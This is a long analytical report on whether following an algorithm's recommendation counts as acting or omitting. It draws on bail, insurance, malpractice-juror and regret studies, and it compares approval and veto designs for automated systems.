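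Some evidence suggests that public scrutiny makes people follow advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examines bail decisions by judges who face competitive partisan elections in the United States. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, but their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct rates changed little. The pattern fits a fear of repercussions, although judges might also get tougher on dangerous-looking defendants before an election without any algorithm.

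The second motive is loss aversion, with the advice as the reference point. Suppose losses count double and the physician refuses advice to treat. If the patient is ill, the physician ends up 4 worse off than if she had followed the advice, which counts as 8. If the patient is healthy, she ends up 1 better off. She is indifferent when 8p = 1 − p, where p is the probability of illness, so her threshold for treating is about 11%. If she refuses advice to withhold treatment, she ends up 1 worse off when the patient is healthy, which counts as 2, and 4 better off when the patient is ill. Her threshold is then 33%.

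Counting losses double thus has the same effect as adding extra losses of 4 and 1. McLaughlin and Spiess prove the general rule that the extra loss equals the ordinary loss from the error multiplied by the loss weight minus one. Loss aversion alone implies larger extra losses for worse errors. It can't produce exactly the 5 and 1 of the example, but a physician with a loss weight of 2 who also feared a lawsuit over a missed illness could easily have those extra losses.

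Only the second motive requires the advice to be the physician's baseline. A physician who fears an audit may see signing the order as entirely her own act and still sign it because refusing is risky. Her threshold would move the same way with either motive, so we couldn't tell from her decisions which one she had.

### Bail in Kentucky

It is hard to test whether advice moves the threshold, because software usually delivers the advice and the prediction together. Albright (2025) used a change in Kentucky law to separate them in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, which studies bail decisions in the state between March 2011 and June 2013.

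Kentucky used a points checklist, mostly about criminal history, to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested before trial. Scores from 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Within a day of the defendant's arrival in jail, a court officer described the case to a judge over the phone. The officer could mention the risk level but didn't give the score. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to be released.

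On 8 June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money from defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation about high-risk defendants, and it didn't change how officers calculated risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

If a recommendation matters only because it conveys a prediction, this one should not have changed judges' decisions, since they could already learn the risk level. Albright's alternative theory is that a recommendation changes the consequences judges face for their mistakes. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible and the public may be angry. If the law recommended the release, the judge can attribute it to the legislature. On this theory, judges should have become more lenient only towards low- and moderate-risk defendants.

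The data covered about 131,000 cases. Before the law, judges required no money in 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases. Afterwards the rate rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, an increase of about half. The rate rose at every risk score from 0 to 13. Albright left out offences for which the same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because that requirement might have changed the mix of defendants.

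Albright also compared defendants on either side of the border between moderate and high risk. Someone with a risk score of 13 is almost as risky as someone with 14, but only the first got the recommendation. After the law took effect, defendants just below the border were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. The recommendation can't explain all of this gap, because judges also heard "moderate" instead of "high", and defendants just above the border more often had earlier felony convictions. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Albright attributes the remaining 6.2 percentage points to the recommendation, an increase of about 40% over the 16% of defendants with a score of 14 who avoided money bail. The earlier gap is less certain than the later one because it comes from less than three months of data.

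The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before. To correct for this, Albright compared cases on either side of the border between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. The results suggested that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases, which lowers the estimated effect for borderline cases to between 30% and 40%. Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, since a judge hardly needs a score to see that they are low-risk. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 points for them too.

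Albright describes a related result from research on sentencing guidelines, a paper-based forerunner of algorithmic advice. Officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence, and judges gave longer or shorter sentences in line with the errors. Together, the two findings are good evidence that advice affects decisions beyond any risk prediction it conveys.

The Kentucky results are weaker evidence that advice sets the baseline for what counts as doing nothing. The recommendation came from the legislature, so judges could also learn from it how lenient lawmakers wanted them to be. About 90% of cases qualified for the recommended leniency, whereas judges had previously been lenient in only 32%. The cut-off was a score of 14, but it would have had to be 4 to match existing practice. A judge might have followed the recommendation because the law had settled a question of values that the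 score left open.

It's also unclear which bail decision is the omission. The defendant is already in jail and would presumably stay there if the judge did nothing, which makes release the act. But judges also impose money bail, which makes release without it look like holding back. On that description, the Kentucky advice was to refrain, and a judge who followed it omitted whether or not the advice sets the baseline. Albright's account of the mechanism doesn't mention inaction. Under a later bail reform in New York, judges said that the law had forced them to release people, but people can offer that excuse for acts as well as for omissions.

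A 2018 brief from the American Constitution Society, a progressive legal organisation, examined reforms in Kentucky and Virginia that used such tools to try to send fewer low-risk offenders to prison or jail. It found little or no effect on incarceration rates, and judges differed enormously in how closely they followed the tools. This doesn't necessarily contradict Albright, who counted initial bail decisions, because some defendants who no longer had to post money could have afforded it and would have gone home anyway. But if advice does set a baseline, it seems to do so much more firmly for some judges than for others.

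### Following because the advice is informative

A simpler explanation is that people follow algorithms because the advice gives them useful information. If so, a physician who follows the advice has changed her mind about the patient, and her decision counts as an action or an omission just as it would have without the algorithm.

Alé-Chilet, Atal and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Experts*, tested this with physicians at ACHS, a non-profit that insures about 2.6 million Chilean workers against accidents at work. The physicians decide whether an injury is work-related. If it is, the patient gets free treatment and full pay while on leave. These decisions are not medical, and many of the physicians are new to them because more than half leave the insurer each year.

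In November 2019, ACHS added a pop-up message to the computers in 25 of its 82 clinics, chosen at random. The message appeared when a physician entered a diagnosis that the insurer had seldom covered, and warned that the diagnosis "has a high probability of being ineligible for coverage". In February 2020, the insurer extended the message to the other clinics.

Physicians who saw the message granted coverage for these diagnoses less often, by 3.9 percentage points from an average of 35%, a relative drop of about 11%. Most of the drop came from diagnoses with intermediate coverage rates, where the right answer is least obvious. Both the information explanation and the threshold model predict this pattern. In the threshold model, an extra loss can only change the decision of a physician who was already fairly close to the threshold.

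A committee in each clinic reviews the previous day's decisions and can overturn them. Reversals fell by about 2 percentage points from a base of about 3%, which Alé-Chilet and colleagues take as a sign that the message improved decisions. That seems likely, but the committee almost never overturns a refusal, so a message that made physicians refuse more people would reduce reversals even if some of the new refusals were wrong.

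Alé-Chilet and colleagues compared physicians to find out why the message worked. If it worked by informing them, it should have had the most effect on those with little experience, because the insurer's long record would add most to what they knew. If it worked through their preferences, for example because they disliked going against it, it could affect physicians who learned nothing from it, and it should have had the most effect on those who had been generous with coverage.

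Experienced physicians reacted more. Each additional year at the insurer was associated with a further fall of 1.6 points in coverage after the message. Physicians who had been generous also reacted more. Alé-Chilet and colleagues take the two results as evidence that preferences, rather than information, explain the reaction, although they credit both in their abstract.

The test of generosity is less decisive than it looks. A physician may grant a lot of coverage because she likes helping patients, or because she overestimates how often the rules allow it. In the second case the message corrects her mistake, so the information explanation also predicts that she will react strongly. The information explanation has more trouble with the result for experience, but years at the insurer are a rough measure of knowledge, and the number of patients a physician had seen with the particular diagnosis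 made no statistically reliable difference. Long-serving physicians may also have known better how much the management cared about coverage, in which case the institutional motive could explain the result.

An online experiment suggests that people often follow advice selectively. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024), participants made 25 imaginary hiring decisions with help from different algorithms. The most useful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would take its advice only when they were unsure themselves. Participants who used it did better than both unassisted participants and the best algorithm on its own. If following were only a way of letting the default stand, people would have little reason to save it for difficult cases.

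### What the threshold model leaves out

The main objection to using the threshold model to support the omission view is that the extra loss is an assumption. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that an error made against advice brings a larger loss, then work out what the physician will do. Even the version with loss aversion assumes that the advice is the reference point. And people can use something as a reference point without thinking of it as inaction. A shopper may compare every price with last week's and still think of buying at last week's price as an action.

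McLaughlin and Spiess also discuss a variant in which overriding adds a fixed loss whether or not it turns out to be a mistake. Suppose the hospital requires a physician to fill in a form whenever she refuses advice to treat, and the nuisance adds a loss of 0.5. Her expected loss is then 4p + 0.5 if she withholds treatment and still 1 − p if she treats. The two are equal when p is 10%, the same threshold that an extra loss of 5 produced. So the physician may follow the advice because she sees the procedure as already under way, because she fears a lawsuit or because she hates forms, and the hospital's records would look much the same in all three cases. The variants differ mainly when she is certain. If the form added a loss of more than 1, she would treat a patient she knew to be healthy, but an extra loss for errors wouldn't make her do that.

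McLaughlin and Spiess's 2024 framework drops the fixed assumption about how advice affects people. It describes each person by the decision they would make without a recommendation, which the paper calls the "active decision", and by whether a recommendation would change it. "Active" here means only that the decision is made without a recommendation, though the word may suggest that following one is passive. In this framework, a physician who studies a recommendation for an hour and then changes her mind to follow it has complied in the same sense as one who accepts it without reading it.

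Albright quotes a school therapist on what it would be like to go against an algorithm that had rated someone high-risk: "you're just going to let them go?" The therapist worries about overriding, as the threshold model assumes, but describes it as letting something happen. On the omission view, that description should fit following the algorithm, not overriding it.

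## The view that conformity matters, not action or inaction

A physician who signs the order an algorithm recommended may find the result fairly easy to live with, even if the procedure harms the patient. The conformity view explains this more plainly than the omission view does, by saying that she did what physicians in her position normally do and has a good answer if anyone asks why. She knows she ordered the procedure, but signing weighs less on her because it was expected. The omission view says that, measured against the advice, signing was a way of doing nothing. On the conformity view, that is the wrong reason for her relief.

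### Three kinds of normal

Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020), in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, reviewed eight psychological effects involving action and inaction, including omission bias and people's attachment to defaults and to the status quo. Using norm theory, they argue that all eight arise because people react to departures from a reference point, and not acting usually matches that point. Where action is the norm, these effects should weaken or reverse.

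The review distinguishes three kinds of normality: what a person usually does, what the situation or her role leads people to expect of her, and what other people do. Following an algorithm's advice may be normal for a physician in all three ways, or in only some of them. A newly hired physician has no habits with the software yet. If a hospital expects its staff to use the algorithm but most of them ignore it, a physician who follows the advice does what the management wants but not what her colleagues do.

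In *What is normal?*, Feldman and colleagues report experiments in which each kind of norm contributed separately to regret and the effects added up. If so, a physician who breaks with her own habit, her colleagues' practice and the hospital's expectations should regret a bad outcome more than one who breaks with only one of them.

This account is weak because "normal" can be defined to fit almost any result. If people regret inaction more, a researcher can say afterwards that action must have been the norm. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the field still has to define when something becomes normal. The most useful experiments are therefore those in which researchers fixed the norm in advance and varied action separately.

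### Mock jurors and unconventional choices

In Prentice and Koehler's *A Normality Bias in Legal Decision Making* (2003), 211 students acted as jurors in a malpractice case. A woman with colon cancer had died, and her family was suing her specialist. After seeing her latest test results, he had either switched her to a different treatment or kept her on the same one. The researchers told some jurors that the treatment she ended up with was conventional and others that it was unconventional. In every version, three credible experts testified that she would have had a normal, cancer-free life on the other treatment, and the defence replied that none of them could be certain.

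In a second case, 92 mock jurors judged a financial adviser whose client had inherited $1 million in shares. The adviser either replaced the shares or kept them, and the resulting portfolio contained either widely owned conventional stocks or less widely owned unconventional ones. Within a year it was worth $300,000. These are the percentages of jurors who found the defendant negligent:

| Defendant's decision | Conventional result | Unconventional result |
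|---|---|---|
| Physician switched the treatment | 48% | 68% |
| Physician kept the treatment | 50% | 62% |
| Adviser replaced the stocks | 45% | 68% |
| Adviser kept the stocks | 48% | 57% |

Whether the defendant had changed anything made almost no difference overall. Jurors found the physician negligent in 58% of cases when he had switched and 56% when he hadn't, and the adviser in 57% and 52%. Whether the choice was conventional made a clear difference in both cases. Jurors also held the adviser more responsible for the loss when the stocks were unconventional, 4.7 against 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. When the students in the malpractice case deliberated in small juries, 76% of the juries found against the physician who had used the unconventional treatment and 50% against the one who had used the conventional one.

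Prentice and Koehler expected the jurors who punished the physician more to be angrier with him as well, but the groups didn't differ on seven questions about negative feelings such as anger, disgust and betrayal. This fits norm theory rather badly, since under that theory abnormal causes provoke stronger feelings. Prentice and Koehler's main explanation is social proof, the habit of judging what is appropriate by what other people do. If most specialists would have given the same treatment, a juror may conclude that it was a reasonable choice, whatever three experts say later.

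However, the "passive" physician in this case isn't very passive, because he keeps giving a cancer patient a treatment that is failing her. Prentice and Koehler varied whether he switched treatments, while the students who judged the vaccine and the brain infection compared intervening with leaving the patient alone. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a dislike of harmful interventions. The estimate is also rough. If the researchers divided the 211 jurors evenly, the 2-point gap between switching and not switching has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so they could have missed a modest penalty for switching.

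They don't claim to have disproved omission bias, but they object that earlier studies rarely held normality constant. In one study, people judged physicians more harshly for active than for passive euthanasia, but active euthanasia was also less normal in the United States, where the study was done. The result might be different in a society where active euthanasia was the norm.

If jurors do rely on convention, following an algorithm should protect a physician only once following it has become conventional. The conformity and omission views therefore differ when an algorithm recommends a treatment that few specialists use. On the omission view, the advice is the baseline, so a physician who follows it has left things alone and should be treated leniently. On the conformity view, she has done something unusual, and the advice helps her only if people regard following an algorithm as normal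 in itself.

In a 1932 case about the tugboat *T. J. Hooper*, an American court held that a whole trade's practice could be unreasonable, as when tug owners failed to fit radios that could receive storm warnings. Prentice and Koehler reported in 2003 that American malpractice law still generally treated conformity to custom as a complete defence. They also suspected that jurors would be slow to question a common practice whatever the legal rule. If so, a physician might be safest from liability when following an algorithm that everyone uses, even if it is wrong.

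### Football coaches after a defeat

Prentice and Koehler told jurors what was conventional. Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002), in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, instead changed what people would expect of someone by changing what had happened to him before. In their study, 165 Dutch students read about two football coaches whose teams had each lost 3–0. One coach had fielded three new players, and the other had left his team unchanged. The students said which coach would feel more regret.

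In a group told that both teams had won their previous match 4–0, 50 of 55 members expected more regret from Steenland, who had made the change, than from Straathof, who had done nothing. In a group told nothing about the previous match, 41 of 55 expected more regret from Steenland. In the group told that both teams had lost 4–0, only 18 of 55 did, and the other 37 expected more regret from Straathof.

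The Steenland story is the clearest case against calling normal behaviour an "omission". Bringing in new players is the expected response to a heavy defeat, so people think that Steenland will feel less regret. But nobody would say that bringing them in was an omission. In the story, he "decides to do something". If advice to operate makes operating the expected response, the physician who operates is in Steenland's position.

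In a second experiment, 75 students rated how responsible each coach was for the defeat and how much he would regret his decision, from 1 (very little) to 7 (very much):

| Previous match | Responsibility: changed team | Responsibility: left team alone | Regret: changed team | Regret: left team alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won | 4.6 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Not mentioned | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
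| Lost | 3.2 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Regret ratings rose with responsibility ratings. When Zeelenberg and colleagues controlled for responsibility, the result of the previous match no longer helped to predict regret. They conclude that a defeat shifts regret because it shifts responsibility onto the coach who didn't respond. In a later experiment with 150 students, responsibility explained only part of the effect.

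The middle row doesn't quite fit this view. With no information about the previous match, the students held the coaches equally responsible but still expected somewhat more regret from the one who had changed his team, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Acting may itself add a little to expected regret, or the students may have assumed that a coach normally keeps his team unless something has gone wrong.

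A bad result doesn't always create an expectation of change. In the third experiment, both coaches run amateur teams in a tournament that includes two top professional clubs. After a defeat by another amateur team, 38 of 50 students expected the coach who changed nothing to feel more regret. After a defeat by professionals, which is weak evidence of an amateur team's quality, the students split 27 to 23. Similarly, a recommendation should make following it the expected course only if people think it is informative. A physician who knows that the algorithm performs badly on patients like hers might take little comfort from having followed it.

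The fourth experiment measured expectations of both regret and disappointment. After an earlier defeat, 32 of 50 students expected the coach who changed nothing to feel more regret, but 37 of 50 expected the coach who made changes to be more disappointed, since he had raised his hopes. Asking only which physician "feels worse" could therefore mix the two feelings, even if people expect one physician to feel more regret and the other more disappointment.

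All these students were guessing how imaginary coaches would feel. People asked about their own regrets from the past week mentioned actions as often as inactions. Zeelenberg and colleagues suggest that people know the reasons for their own choices and can defend them, whereas a short story usually gives no reasons for a character's choices.

### A decision one can defend

According to norm theory, a normal choice brings less regret because it is harder to imagine having done something else. Connolly and Zeelenberg, in *Regret in decision making*, proposed a different account, decision justification theory, in which regret comes partly from seeing that another option would have turned out better and partly from blaming oneself for a decision one can't justify. Normal choices would then bring less regret because doing what others do is usually a respectable reason.

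The two accounts often make the same predictions. Reb and Connolly (2007) tried to separate them in *The Effects of Action, Normality, and Decision Carefulness on Anticipated Regret*. In their first study, 76 American students read about two mothers deciding whether to vaccinate a small child against flu. The vaccine and the disease carried about the same risk of equally serious illness. Some students read that both mothers vaccinated, and the others read that neither did. In each version, one mother did what most people she knew had done and the other did the opposite, and both children were very ill for almost three weeks.

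The students imagined themselves in each mother's place and anticipated more regret when she had gone against her friends and family. They also rated how justifiable each decision was, and differences in these ratings statistically accounted for the effect of normality. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the students rated regret first. Someone who has just said that a mother would bitterly regret her choice may feel obliged to call it hard to justify.

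The second and third studies are more persuasive. In the second, students anticipated more regret after a careless decision than after a careful one. In the third, they learned how carefully someone had decided and whether the choice was normal, and only care affected anticipated regret. The researchers later ran a study that also specified whether the person had acted, and again only care had a significant effect.

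The conformity view has two versions, one based on normality and the other on justification, and they differ on how a physician should feel when she signs without opening the patient's file. Under the normality version, she should feel fairly comfortable, provided her colleagues sign too. Under the justification version, she should feel bad because she can't point to any thinking of her own. A physician who studies the case for an hour and then overrides the algorithm should feel better under the justification version than under the normality version.

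Reb and Connolly also separate the reasons a person finds good enough for herself from the reasons she expects others to accept. A mother who refuses a vaccine on a fortune-teller's advice may feel entirely justified and still give her doctor another explanation. The reverse could easily happen with an algorithm. A physician who distrusts the software may follow its recommendation because a review board will accept that as a reason, and then blame herself if the patient is harmed, even though nobody else does.

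### A test with two quantities

The omission view and the conformity view both predict that overriding will weigh more heavily than following. Splitting that weight into two quantities helps to tell the views apart. This report introduces the following scheme, which none of these studies uses.

Suppose that the patient suffers the same harm in each of the four cases, and that the procedure and the infection were equally risky. Let *a* be the extra burden of having caused the harm by a bodily action, such as operating, and let *d* be the extra burden of having gone against the advice. "Burden" can mean the physician's regret, her felt responsibility or the blame others assign. A study should measure these separately because regret and blame can differ, as they did for the two men who picked up hitch-hikers.

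If the advice changes which option counts as an omission, a physician who follows advice to operate has made an omission. Following the advice then carries no extra burden, and overriding it always carries the extra burden *d*. If conformity is a separate factor, operating is an action regardless of the advice, so it carries *a*, and operating against the advice carries *a* plus *d*. The view that following advice to act is simply an action leaves out *d*.

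| Physician's choice | Advice reclassifies the options | Conformity is a separate factor | Only action counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows advice to act | 0 | *a* | *a* |
| Overrides advice to act | *d* | *d* | 0 |
| Follows advice to refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides advice to refrain | *d* | *a* + *d* | *a* |

Comparing the two physicians who follow the advice distinguishes the hypotheses. Under the first, the one who operated should feel no worse than the one who held back, and under the second, she should feel worse by *a*. Comparing the two who override the advice gives a second estimate of *a*, because under the second hypothesis the one who operated should again feel worse by *a*. If *a* is 1 point on a rating scale and *d* is 2, the burdens from top to bottom are 0, 2, 0 and 2 in the second column and 1, 2, 0 and 3 in the third.

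A stricter conformity view holds that action never mattered and that earlier researchers mistook abnormality for it. On this view, *a* is zero and the second and third columns are identical, which makes the view harder to distinguish from reclassification. Telling them apart takes another group of physicians who get no advice, in a setting where operating and waiting are equally common. If operating weighs more than waiting for this group, and the difference disappears once there is advice to operate, the advice has changed how people see the operation. If there is no difference even without advice, reclassification cannot explain the results.

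In the coaches' case, changing the team stands in for bodily action, and the lesson of the previous match for advice. Changing the team should weigh *a* + *d* more than leaving it alone after a win, and *a* − *d* more after a defeat. In the regret ratings, these gaps are 1.9 and −1.9. Their average gives *a* = 0 and half their difference gives *d* = 1.9, so on these figures only conformity counted.

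The results of the direct question are less clear. Over the three experiments that asked it, 91% of students expected more regret from the coach who changed a winning team, but only 69% expected more from the coach who kept a losing one. An *a* above zero would produce that imbalance, but so would a norm of changing the team after a defeat that is weaker than the norm of keeping it after a win. The scheme can't separate these explanations because it uses a single *d* for both norms. The group that heard nothing about the previous match doesn't settle the question either. Its gap of 0.9 could be an *a* that the other groups lost when they learned the result, as reclassification would predict, or it could reflect a mild expectation that coaches keep their teams.

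The scheme also assumes that *a* and *d* are additive, so that operating adds the same amount whether or not the physician has followed the advice. Research on the status quo gives this some support. Baron and Ritov found that people preferred the status quo independently of their preference for omissions, and they describe similar results by Maurice Schweitzer. Prentice and Koehler cite Schweitzer's work as evidence that the two effects are additive. But in an earlier study by Ritov and Baron, the preference for the status quo disappeared when both options required action. An algorithm's recommendation also differs from a status quo, because the algorithm can recommend a change.

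In the mock-jury figures, changing course raised the share of negligence findings among defendants whose choice was unconventional, by 6 points for the physician and 11 for the adviser. Among those who had chosen conventionally, it lowered the share by 2 and 3 points, respectively. The groups were small enough that this pattern could be due to chance. If it is real, people count an action against someone mainly when she has also departed from the norm. The two physicians who follow the algorithm would then feel equally untroubled, which would look like reclassification. The missing *a* would appear only among those who override, so an experiment that compared only followers would not detect it.

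## What happens if the human does nothing

In the hospital described so far, the patient has the procedure only if the physician signs. Another hospital could set up the same software so that when the algorithm recommends the procedure, the system books it for noon, and it goes ahead unless the physician cancels it. The risks and the advice are the same in both hospitals. But if the physician does nothing, her patient goes untreated in the first hospital and has the procedure in the second. On the last of the four answers, following a recommendation to operate is therefore an action in the first hospital and an omission in the second.

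### Approval and veto

In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale of automation that runs from a human doing the whole task to a computer doing all of it. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. In the revised version on PetroWiki, a petroleum engineers' online encyclopaedia, the computer carries out its chosen action "if human approves" at level 5, an approval system, and "unless human disapproves" at level 6, a veto system. SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, has a similar scale in an article about air traffic control, in which the person at level 6 has only a limited time to veto.

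The same hospital might require approval for surgery but let repeat blood tests go ahead unless someone objects. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far.

Pilots call the two arrangements management by consent and management by exception. *Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred consent, mostly because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards exception when they were short of time, had a heavy workload or faced a less critical task. Busy physicians might well feel the same, but they are also the physicians least likely to use a veto.

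The choice between the two can greatly change what happens to patients. Richardson (2020), in *How Should Clinicians’ Performance Be Assessed*, cites a US hospital that used to refer heart patients for rehabilitation only if someone opted in. When it switched to referring them unless someone opted out, the referral rate rose from at most 15% to as much as 90%. Neither these figures nor the scale of levels shows whether the staff who let a referral through felt they had done nothing. As Smart Information Flow Technologies, a research company, points out, the scale describes who has the authority to act without asking, and gives little information about what the human and the machine are each doing.

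### Frank and Henry

Better evidence comes from a study that did not involve advice from computers. People tend to keep things as they are, which psychologists call status-quo bias. Doing nothing usually keeps things as they are, so it is hard to tell whether people prefer the current state or dislike acting. In *Status-quo and omission biases*, Ritov and Baron (1992) separated these two explanations by using stories in which things change unless someone objects.

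Frank and Henry each have an investment manager who asks before switching their shares and goes ahead unless they object, which is in effect a veto system. Frank owns shares in company B and doesn't object to switching to company A. Henry owns shares in company A and objects to switching to company B. Both men end up with company A and later learn that they would have been $1,200 better off with company B. Frank's shares were switched although he did nothing, while Henry had to act to keep his.

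Twenty students ranked Frank and Henry together with Paul, who considered switching but didn't, and George, who switched on his own initiative. They gave 1 to the man who would feel worst and higher numbers to those who would feel better, with ties allowed. They did the same for four other stories. In one, an airline asks a passenger whether he minds moving to another flight, which then crashes. In another, a taxi driver asks whether his passenger objects to a shortcut, and she misses her plane. These are the mean ranks:

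| Story | Kept things the same by doing nothing (Paul) | Changed things by acting (George) | Let a change happen by not objecting (Frank) | Objected and kept things the same (Henry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 3.55 | 2.00 | 2.05 | 1.60 |
| Shares | 3.35 | 2.05 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| University course | 3.10 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.55 |
| Job | 3.35 | 2.05 | 2.30 | 1.40 |
| Taxi | 3.50 | 1.75 | 2.15 | 1.65 |

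The students expected Henry to feel worse than Frank in all five stories. Fourteen of them ranked the two that way in most stories, and four ranked them the opposite way. If people mainly regretted change, the students should have expected Frank to feel worse, so Ritov and Baron conclude that acting makes people feel worse about a bad outcome.

But Frank isn't very comfortable either. His average rank across the stories is 2.13, much closer to George's 1.99 than to Paul's 3.37. Ritov and Baron suggest that being able to accept or reject a change makes the other option seem closer, perhaps because somebody else has fixed the moment for deciding. If so, it matters how a veto system presents the choice. A physician who sees "this procedure will go ahead at noon unless you object" is in Frank's position, while one whose hospital follows a standing protocol without consulting her is more like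 Paul and might feel better about the same harm.

The stories also don't include anyone in an approval system. George acted to change his shares, but no manager had suggested it. We can't tell from his rank how he would have felt if he had agreed to a manager's proposal.

Henry both acted and turned down his manager's proposal, so a conformity theorist could say that he feels bad only because he went against the proposal. The second experiment helps address this objection.

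### When the same choice needs a key press

Fifty students chose between pairs of options, such as a student loan that took a larger share of salary and one that took more years to repay. The other problems involved library rules, bank accounts, restaurant vouchers and medical insurance. The students had first adjusted one option until the two seemed equally attractive, so neither should have been much better. Each problem came in nine versions, which independently varied the current option and the option that took effect if the student did nothing.

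Ritov and Baron compared students' choices across versions of the same problem. Each problem had six pairs of versions that differed only in which option required action. Students chose differently in 1.49 of the six pairs on average, and 72% of those changes favoured inaction. Another six pairs differed only in which option was the status quo. Students chose differently in 1.55 of these on average, but only 51% of the changes favoured the status quo, which is no better than chance. So neither factor changed the choice most of the time, and when choices did change, only the preference for inaction was consistent.

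"Doing nothing" in this experiment meant pressing the space bar, while acting meant pressing a letter key. Both took about the same physical effort, so the students seem to have been responding to what would happen by default. When software requires a click both to accept advice and to decline it, one of the clicks may still feel like doing nothing if it only confirms what the system was going to do anyway.

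Some versions had no current option, so nobody could have proposed changing it. The preference for inaction was 67% in those versions and 71% in the versions with a current option, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ritov and Baron infer that the effect is not just a reluctance to reverse someone else's suggestion. This is a fair answer to the conformity theorist, with two reservations. People sometimes read a default as an implied recommendation, so even the versions without a proposal may have conveyed advice. And the 71% combines versions in which students had to object to a change with versions in which they had to ask for one, so it doesn't isolate people in Henry's position.

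The third experiment set the two biases against each other. Twenty-five students first chose between options A and B. Later they learned that one of these was in place and would be replaced by the other unless they objected. When the option being replaced was the one they had preferred, they failed to object 27% of the time. When it was the one they had rejected, they objected, and so kept it, only 10% of the time. So they were more likely to lose a preferred option by staying silent than to keep a rejected one because it was already in place. Still, they objected to losing their preferred option 73% of the time, even though the options were closely matched and little was at stake. People in a veto system seem to use the veto much of the time when they have a view of their own.

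These results suggest that when advice needs approval, a physician who finds the choice close will lean towards not signing. Advice gains the appeal of inaction only if it takes effect by itself. Ritov and Baron say that loss aversion can explain their findings only if people use the omission as their reference point, whatever the current state of affairs. In a veto system, following the advice is the omission, so the advice becomes the baseline, as the omission view claims it always does. With the earlier illustrative weight of 1.2 on losses, the physician's margin in favour of the safer procedure would be 2 in an approval system and 9 in a veto system.

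### Does the current state of affairs matter too?

According to Baron and Ritov, Maurice Schweitzer also found that people preferred omissions when neither option was the status quo. But he found that people preferred the status quo when neither option was an omission, an effect that was supposedly absent from the 1992 study. He seems to have shown that status-quo bias, as researchers usually measure it, contains two separate effects.

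The two studies' results differ less than they seem to. In the 1992 versions where both options required action, 62% of the changed choices favoured the status quo, a statistically reliable preference. Baron and Ritov's later summary that the study found no such preference is therefore too strong. The preference disappeared, at 49%, only in the versions where students could also do nothing. Both studies found that inaction attracts people in its own right, and both probably show some attachment to the status quo as well.

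This affects systems that make a change unless someone objects. Suppose a patient has taken the same blood-pressure drug for years, and the software will replace it on Monday unless the physician objects. Staying silent is the omission, but objecting keeps the familiar drug. The 1992 results suggest that physicians would usually stay silent, but Schweitzer's result gives some reason to expect more objections than if the software were prescribing a new drug to a patient who took none.

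*A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion* (Gal, 2006) offers a simpler explanation of why people leave things alone. Gal argues that people change something only if they have a motive to, and that their preferences are often too vague to give them one. He asked 110 students to imagine owning a quarter minted in Denver or Philadelphia and offered to swap it for one from the other city. More than 85% kept their coin, although the coins were worth the same and swapping took no real effort. Loss aversion doesn't explain this, because students who swapped would have lost nothing.

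Gal's students kept their coin by doing nothing, so his result can't separate a preference for the current state from a preference for inaction. But the idea also applies to the physician. If she can't decide whether the procedure is worthwhile, she has no motive to intervene in either hospital. She won't sign in the approval system, and she won't cancel the noon booking in the veto system. Her patient will therefore have the procedure only under the veto system, although the physician's opinion is the same in both. This explanation doesn't assume that she feels less responsible for what she lets happen.

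### The four features in a veto system

Of the four features that mattered most in the stories by Spranca and colleagues, three made signing an order look like an action. Here are the same features when the procedure goes ahead unless the physician cancels it:

| Feature | She stays silent, and the procedure causes the damage | She cancels, and the infection causes the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Did she move to bring it about? | No: omission | Yes: action |
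| Would it have happened in her absence? | Yes: omission | No: action |
| Would it have happened if she hadn't known she could affect it? | Yes: omission | No: action |
| Is there another obvious cause? | Yes, the algorithm: omission | Yes, the infection: omission |

All four features now favour calling the follower's conduct an omission, and it also counts as one under Bennett's definition. The algorithm gives her a better excuse than before, since it would have led to the procedure without her.

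This classification applies only to the physician who watches the booking. Someone still has to perform the procedure, and if she is also the surgeon, her incision is an action however the software is set up. The clearest case of a veto system is one in which a machine also does the physical work, such as a pump that adjusts a drug dose by itself. In other cases, a veto system mostly moves the act from the person who would have signed the order to the people who carry it out, and they may assume that she approved it.

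Whether the physician acts also depends on when we imagine her absent. Suppose the software asks each physician on her first day whether to book its recommendations automatically, and she says yes in January. In June, while she is on holiday, a procedure booked this way harms a patient. The booking did not need her in June, but it would not have happened if she had been absent in January. It seems reasonable to say that she acted in January and omitted to act in June, and that people who blame her will point to January. If the hospital's management chose the setting, people will more likely blame management.

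The four features don't measure how much thought anyone gave to the patient. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents to study whether time pressure, display design and the type of conflict affected the pilots' ability to make informed decisions about the machine's proposals. A person can consent without understanding what she has consented to. A physician who signs an order without reading it has acted, according to three of the four features, while one who reads the file for an hour and decides to let the noon booking stand has omitted to act. In this case, the word "action" applies to the physician who didn't really decide.

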